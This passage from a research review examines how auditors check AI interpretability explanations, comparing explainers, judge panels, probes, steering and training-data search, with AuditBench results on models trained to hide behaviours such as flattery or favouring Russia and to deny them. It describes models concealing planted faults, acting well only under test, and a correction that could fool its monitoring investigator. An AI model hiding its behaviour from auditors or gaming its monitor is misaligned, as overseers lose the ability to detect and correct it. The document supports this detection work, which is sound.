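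Mixing models therefore helped, but the models' failures were still far from independent. Single-model groups were still more reliable in absolute terms (0.94 against 0.91), probably because the strongest models had more solutions left after the basic tests and so made up more of those groups. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs, than on ordinary inputs, which is a problem for auditors because they care most about unusual cases.

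Some pairs of models had much less overlap than others, and the pair with the least was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stronger models tended to have more distinctive failures, in contrast to the results on exam questions, but the 12 models were mostly small or old by 2026 standards. Nogueira and colleagues suggest choosing partners by their measured overlap instead of mixing whatever is available, which seems right for explainers too.

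Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reached a similar conclusion about software from human teams. Diversity gives some gain in reliability, but people disagree about how much, and the dependence between versions in a particular system is hard to assess. Ron and colleagues also cite an argument by Littlewood and Miller that varying the development method may help. A small change to Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows how. If explainers from families A and B find different features hard, then

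P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

and the covariance can be zero or even negative. A different developer helps only if its models struggle with different features.

### Panels of judges from different families

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed judging models' answers with a panel of smaller language models from different families instead of a single large model. They reported that the panel judged better than the large model, cost less and showed less bias towards models from the judges' own families. Part of the benefit comes from averaging and doesn't require the judges' errors to be independent. If one of three judges scores models from its own family 0.3 too high and the other two are unbiased, the panel's average is only 0.1 too high.

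Later evidence gives less support to the idea that panels remove shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges gave especially generous ratings to weaker models from their own developer, and a mixed panel would dilute this bias. But a panel can't correct a mistake that most of its members make, as the majority vote on the Colombian law questions showed.

Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure each judge's error separately for each model it judges. For automated interpretability, this would mean testing every scorer on labels of known quality from every explainer. If a scorer accepts 20% of one explainer's wrong labels and 50% of another's, a single error rate for the scorer would hide the difference. This approach needs many more labels of known quality than the 19 neuron puzzles provide.

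### What interpretability researchers have proposed

Oikarinen and Weng use different models as explainer and simulator, so that a label based on a misunderstanding is less likely to score highly. This targets errors that the explainer and simulator share, and it doesn't require the explainer to differ from the subject model. DECODE compares labels from three explainers, although these could also share biases.

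Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes a research agenda that relies on a single explainer and seeks diversity from other sources. In one of its examples, a doctor asks a medical model whether a patient should have surgery, then asks which biological factors the model considered. An "investigator" trained to answer questions about that model's activations replies that the patient's hair colour was one. The doctor says that hair colour shouldn't matter, and an agent changes the model's weights until the investigator answers "No" when asked whether it influenced the decision.

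In the agenda, Barez notes Li and colleagues' finding that outside explainers do worse, and argues that people can trust the investigator on whatever its training taught it to detect. The agenda's measures of success are whether experts find real errors and whether the corrections work. Barez also warns that a model corrected by a group of experts may absorb their biases and blind spots, and recommends a diverse group.

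The same warning applies to the investigator, because the system uses it both to correct the medical model and to check whether the correction worked. Training could change the medical model so that the investigator answers "No" while the model still uses hair colour. The agenda's other checks, which test the model's decisions on varied patients and look for substitutes for the removed factor, would probably catch many such cases. An investigator from another family that wasn't used in the correction would be a useful extra check, because the medical model would never have been trained to change that investigator's answers.

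### Why different developers may not be enough

Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and probably from each other's writing, since the web now contains a lot of it. Explainers can also share errors that come from the data used to train them to explain. Bauer and colleagues trained Qwen-based oracles on questions that Claude wrote. Li and colleagues trained their Llama and Qwen explainers on the same labels from Neuronpedia, so any systematic error in those labels could reach both. An auditor who wants independent explainers should ask who wrote their training examples as well as who made the underlying models.

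Training an explainer on the outputs of another company's model is less of a problem than building both models from the same base model. In the subliminal learning experiments, a preference hidden in lists of numbers passed mainly between models that started from the same weights. But mistakes that are visible in the training data, such as a wrong label, can pass between any two models.

An outside explainer also reads activations less well, as Li and colleagues' results showed. Some loss is tolerable. If the main explainer misses 10% of faults and the outsider's errors are independent of its errors, the outsider could miss up to 70% of faults and the two together would still miss no more than the main explainer and the near-copy. But such a weak explainer would probably also report many faults that don't exist, and someone would have to check them. The loss doesn't arise in the same way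 when the explainer works from text excerpts, as in OpenAI's original procedure, because it never reads another model's activations directly.

Companies don't normally give rivals the weights or activations of their commercial models, which makes it harder to use explainers from different developers. This is less of a problem for the company that built the model, because it can train another company's open-weight model as an explainer on its own computers. Anthropic's audit of Haiku 3.5 used only Claude models, but Anthropic could have added an explainer built on Qwen or Gemma without giving outsiders access. An outside auditor who wants to compare explainers from several families depends on the company to supply the activations, or at least excerpts marked with activation values.

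### Using disagreement

Some safety systems use a second program only to detect disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run side by side and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. In a Swedish railway system, signals turn red when the two programs disagree. Neither system has to determine which program is right, because the plane can land safely with backup procedures and a stopped train is safe.

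Eckhardt and Lee were wary of this approach for critical functions, because there may be nobody who can take over when the programs disagree. But when explainers disagree about a feature, the auditor can leave the label open and ask a person to look at it.

Suppose two explainers each label 1,000 features, and an auditor reviews every feature on which they disagree. The main explainer gets 100 labels wrong. To take the worst case, suppose that whenever both explainers are wrong, their labels match. The partners are the near-copy and the weaker independent explainer from before, now with error rates for labels of 10% and 25%:

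| Second explainer | Labels to review | Main explainer's errors found | Errors left among matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 60 | 30 | 70 of 940 (7.4%) |
| Weaker, independent | 300 | 75 | 25 of 700 (3.6%) |

The independent partner finds more errors but gives the reviewer more to check, because most of the disagreements come from its own mistakes. Checking the disagreements with either partner finds errors at a higher rate than checking random labels, since 300 random labels would contain only about 30 of the main explainer's errors.

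To tell a real disagreement between explainers from a difference in wording, it is safer for the auditor to compare the activations their labels predict than the labels themselves. "Facts" and "general knowledge" predict much the same activations, while "facts" and "popular misconceptions" predict opposite activations on many passages. Barez's agenda describes a suitable test for competing hypotheses. If one explanation of a neuron is "patient age" and another is "risk factors", the system can try a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly one with few. A person is then needed only if the results fit neither label, or if the explainers differ on something that changing the input can't settle.

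Agreement between explainers is much weaker evidence than it seems. In the table, a matching label from the near-copy reduces the chance that the main explainer is wrong only from 10% to 7.4%. Knight and Leveson make the same criticism of two earlier software experiments, which counted an output as correct whenever both programs agreed and so could have missed errors the programs shared. Explainers may also agree because they saw the same unrepresentative excerpts, or because both wrote a label so vague that almost nothing could contradict it.

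Reviewing only disagreements removes the mistakes peculiar to one explainer and leaves the ones both explainers share, so the labels can look cleaner while the blind spots remain. Reviewing a random sample of matching labels would show how common the shared errors are. A careful review of 100 matching labels should find about seven errors with the near-copy and about four with the independent partner. The reviewer has to be able to recognise the errors, so a label that depends on whether a claim is true should come with a reference source for the claim.

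## Checking explanations with different kinds of method

An auditor can check an explanation with a different kind of method rather than another language model. A search of the training data can find a document that no model would have guessed at, and changing the subject model's activations has an effect that doesn't depend on how anyone reads a passage. These methods have their own blind spots, though, and most still use a language model somewhere.

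### Six other methods

| Method | What it assumes | What it can miss | Where a language model still enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The information lies along one direction in activation space | Anything nobody thought to look for | Choosing the property, writing labelled examples |
| Vocabulary readout | Middle-layer activations translate into words | Ideas without a one-word name, and relations between ideas | Picking the telling words from a long list |
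| SAE features | The dictionary has a feature for the fault | Concepts that were rare in the SAE's training data | Labelling and filtering features |
| Intervention on activations | A change in one place has a predictable effect | Behaviour that the model computes in several places | Predicting the effect and judging the output |
| Training-data search | The fault comes from text that the auditor can search | Faults that come from rewards, or from hints spread over many documents | Choosing queries, reading the results |
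| Behavioural tests | Some test will provoke the fault | Rare triggers, and good behaviour put on for a test | Writing prompts, grading responses |

A probe computes w · h + b from an activation h, with weights w and offset b learned from labelled examples, and outputs yes if the result is above zero. Such a simple calculation leaves little room for invented details like those an NLA produces, but a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the probes that recovered the secret word distinguished among five words, all known in advance.

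The Jacobian lens is a vocabulary readout that, unlike the older logit lens, first estimates how an activation would affect the final layer. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used it on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained to choose low doses for Asian patients. On one medical question, the readout for one model included the patient's race and the words "minimal" and "minimizing". The readout for another model with the same bias showed only the race. An auditor who saw only the race would know that the model had represented it, but not how the model used it.

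SAE features can pass through several language models before an auditor sees them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used features that already had labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded those it considered low-level or syntactic, then dropped tokens whose remaining features didn't form a coherent theme. The investigator that read the rest was also Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku wrongly discarded an informative feature, the investigator would never see it.

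In behavioural tests, the model being explained (the subject) produces the evidence. In the CHIVE experiments, Karvonen and colleagues edited a prompt and ran the subject again, so the investigating model's expectations couldn't change how the subject responded. However, language models chose the edits, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response showed the behaviour.

An outside model also seems nearly as accurate as the subject model at predicting changes in the subject's behaviour, a test that involves no activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-explanation on a similar task, so this isn't settled.

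### Checking an explanation against the training data

Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over five such conversations. Its explanations mentioned the language of the answer well before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In one conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

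The model seemed to infer the user's native language from flimsy cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

Finding malformed examples in the training set is a strong check on the explanation, because a misconception shared by the two models couldn't have put them there. It doesn't prove that the examples caused the switching. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether the switching stops.

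Searching the training data would have tested a guess just as well. When Karvonen and colleagues had models guess from a description alone, Opus 4.1 named malformed training data as its first hypothesis in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3 of 10. An auditor who can search the training data therefore doesn't need to know whether a hypothesis came from the activations or from the explainer's general knowledge.

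### Checking an explanation by steering

Opus 4.6's couplet began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's explanation of the line break, before the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. No document could show whether a model plans its rhymes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanation by intervening, in the experiment that swapped "rabbit" for "mouse".

The researchers added Δ, the difference between the reconstructions of the edited and original explanations, to the subject's activation h at the line break:

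h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The steering succeeded roughly 50% of the time, with endings in "mouse" or "house", and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Half is a high rate for this test because neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the model would rarely choose them without the push. The result doesn't fully establish planning, since the edited explanation contained the word "mouse" and the push may simply have made that word more likely. The experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty" avoids this problem because the edit didn't name the numbers the model then chose.

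The failures are harder to interpret. The explanation could be wrong, but the plan could also be spread over several tokens, matter most at another layer, or have been distorted by the reconstructor. Replacing the activation outright didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

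Suppose an intervention succeeds for half of true explanations and for 5% of false ones. (These rates are invented. The 50% in the experiment is a share of completions for one prompt.) If an explanation starts out equally likely to be true or false, a success raises its probability of being true to 91%, but a failure lowers it only to 34%. An auditor who rejected every explanation that failed would reject half of the true ones.

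Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked a third explanation with attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features influence an output. A rigged tool had returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question. The graph showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the question and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. This check depends on feature labels, but a person can easily verify a label about final digits.

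### Whether more tools find more faults

*AuditBench* compares the widest range of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to admit it. The investigator could always chat with the subject, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 16 runs for each model:

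| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text, written in bulk by a helper model, for the subject to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversations from the helper in which the subject wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Questions from the helper with the first words of the subject's reply filled in | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
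| Steering the subject's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three are behavioural tests, and they worked because a language model wrote many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with subjects that had learned their behaviour from documents and had milder training against confessing, where success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On subjects whose training also penalised confessions, success fell by about 4 points.

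Different tools found different faults. When subject models had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with an activation oracle. No activation-based tool helped find a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The investigator found that habit in 15 of 16 runs when the subject wrote the user's messages, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

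Sheshadri and colleagues never pooled the findings of separate tools, but their figures allow a rough estimate for two behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator found deference to users in 17 of 64 runs and an overriding concern for animal welfare in 60. With Petri's summaries, it found them in 41 and 37. The table estimates what two runs per subject would find if runs succeeded independently:

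| Runs | Average share of the two behaviours found |
|---|---|
| Chat alone, once | 60.2% |
| Petri summaries, once | 60.9% |
| Chat alone, twice | 72.8% |
| Petri summaries, twice | 84.6% |
| One of each | 85.5% |

Combining the two tools looks far better than a single run of either, but barely better than repeating the Petri run. The estimate probably overstates the benefit of repeating Petri, because every Petri run on a subject reads the same 50 summaries and so may miss the same things. Even so, a fair test of a combination should compare it with extra runs of the best single tool.

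The hidden-motive audit of Haiku 3.5 is a more direct test, because it gave the same agent different combinations of tools. Adding an NLA raised the success rate when the agent had access to all the training data. When the agent had access only to the pretraining data, which contained the invented Oxford documents, search worked well alone and adding an NLA did not help.

The agent with only the pretraining data did better than the agent with all the training data. The second agent mostly searched the data from later training, apparently because it assumed that misalignment begins there. A language model's assumptions can therefore limit even a method that involves no explanation. Barez argues that no single interpretability tool is best and proposes a system in which an agent chooses among them. The agent's assumptions could limit that system in the same way.

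Wang and colleagues audited 163 models with planted medical biases, adding one tool at a time to ordinary questioning. SAE features, the Jacobian lens and steering towards honesty all helped the auditor find a racial bias, but steering made an age bias harder to find. None of these studies shows that a mixture of tools reliably beats the best single tool. *AuditBench* suggests one reason, which is that an investigator with a new tool puts effort into it that would otherwise go into its own questions. Running tools separately and pooling the findings may therefore work better than giving them all to one agent.

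### A table of faults against methods

Whether two methods miss the same faults is measurable when the faults are known:

1. Plant faults of several kinds in copies of a model, each in more than one way, and keep some copies healthy.
2. Run every method separately on every copy, several times and with the same budget, without telling the operator which copies are healthy.
3. Record which faults each method finds in at least half of its runs.
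4. For every group of methods, count the faults that all of them miss, and compare this with the number expected if their misses were independent.
5. Compare the best combination with extra runs of the best single method.

Here is an invented result for ten faults:

| Planted fault | Main explainer | Second explainer | Training-data search | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters users | found | found | **missed** | found |
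| Promotes its maker | found | **missed** | found | found |
| Invents citations | **missed** | found | **missed** | found |
| Hard-codes test answers | found | found | **missed** | found |
| Favours one country | found | found | found | **missed** |
| Hides a secret word | found | found | **missed** | **missed** |
| Obeys a trigger phrase | **missed** | **missed** | found | **missed** |
| Repeats a medical myth | **missed** | **missed** | **missed** | found |
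| Makes up facts about obscure places | **missed** | **missed** | found | found |
| Tries to please graders | found | found | found | **missed** |

The main explainer misses four faults. Each of the other methods can be compared with it, using the error consistency k from the exam studies:

| Partner | Partner's own misses | Faults both miss | Expected if independent | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second explainer | 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.58 |
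| Training-data search | 5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Behavioural tests | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.25 |

The second explainer and the behavioural tests have the same miss rate, but of the four faults the main explainer misses, the second explainer catches one and the tests catch three. Even the training-data search, which misses more faults than any other method, catches more of those four than the second explainer does.

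Together, the main explainer, the search and the tests find all ten faults, but ten is too few to trust that result. If all three missed the same 25% of faults in the long run, they would still have about a 6% chance of finding all ten. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 5% would take about 59 different faults with no joint misses, whereas *AuditBench* has only 14 behaviours.

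### The price of accepting any alarm

Following up an alarm from any method catches the most faults, but the false alarms add up too. If n independent methods each raise a false alarm on a share f of healthy cases, the share with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If four methods each raise false alarms on 5% of healthy features, independently of one another, at least one of them will flag about 18.5% of those features (1 − 0.95⁴). Out of 1,000 healthy features, an auditor would have to investigate about 185, instead of 50 with a single method. The share would be smaller if the methods tended to raise false alarms on the same features, and it would reach 20% if their false alarms never overlapped.

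Requiring at least two of the four methods to agree would cut the false alarms to 1.4%, but it would undo much of the benefit of using different methods. In the invented table, the main explainer, the search and the tests together find all ten faults, but at least two of the three agree on only six. An auditor could instead make each method stricter, with a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%. This would keep the total for four methods at 5%, but each method would miss more real faults.

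*AuditBench* can't measure the harm from false positives, because every subject has a hidden behaviour and nine wrong guesses don't count against a right one. Its results suggest that the harm is substantial, since steering subjects towards honesty often made them claim misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the conversation. An auditor can find a secret word by looking for a concept that is active when the subject begins its reply but appears nowhere in the prompt. Gemma's mistake about randomNum was a natural fault. Its cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, the parameter names, and nothing in the activations stood out as foreign.

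Planting a fault can also make it unrealistically hard to find by damaging the subject. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the subjects from *Pando*, the study of random decision rules, with a method that teaches a model to prefer one response over another instead of imitating the right one. The new versions kept more of the original model's general abilities and reasoned more like it. The logit lens improved most on the subjects whose abilities improved most.

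Their medical models show that this has no simple correction. Among models with the racial bias, those that kept more medical knowledge gave more revealing Jacobian lens readouts (a correlation of 0.49), but among models with a bias about women, those that kept more conversational ability gave less revealing readouts (a correlation of −0.40).

A better response is to make planted faults more realistic and more varied. Wang and colleagues suggest moving a trained model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

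W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained.

For one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong. Lowering q further brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style closer to the original's, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too weak to be useful.

Claude models wrote the conversations and documents used to plant the behaviours in *AuditBench*, and a Claude model then looked for those behaviours. A fault that Claude can describe is presumably easier for Claude to recognise, so a test for shared misconceptions should include some faults from outside sources, such as medical reviews that correct common errors.

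### Hypotheses and human time

Probes, steering experiments and targeted searches can only test for something that somebody has already thought of. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this matters much. They expect that a leading model could name roughly the right cause of most unexpected behaviours within 10 to 100 guesses, which would make choosing between hypotheses the harder problem. Testing that many guesses also risks false positives, since at a false-alarm rate of 5%, about five of every 100 wrong hypotheses would be confirmed.

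Guesses that are easy to generate also don't help if the model generating them doesn't detect anything to explain. A model that has learned a medical myth as fact won't propose a probe for it. Open-ended methods are more useful here, since nobody has to ask the right question first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted statement from an NLA is also better evidence than an oracle's answer, because asking an oracle whether, for example, the model identified the user as a Russian speaker suggests the answer. An auditor could start with unprompted statements and test the surprising ones by other means.

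Human checks are slow, but people don't have to make all of them. A CHIVE investigation that ran 10 to 15 experiments cost about $1.90 in model fees. If checking a suspicious feature cost the same, checking the 185 false alarms would cost about $350, and people would see only the features that still looked suspicious afterward. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes a similar division of tasks among software agents, people helped by agents, and people working alone. The practitioners it studied wanted to know what an audit had covered and how it had produced its findings, and they thought the auditing agents needed evaluation too. A table of faults against methods would supply some of this information.

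People are hardest to replace when an explanation is accurate but the subject model's reasoning is wrong. In one of Barez's examples, a medical model links a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor knows that the patient belongs to a smaller group in which iron deficiency looks different. All six methods could confirm that the model relied on the usual association, but the doctor would still be needed to recognise that the association doesn't apply to this patient.
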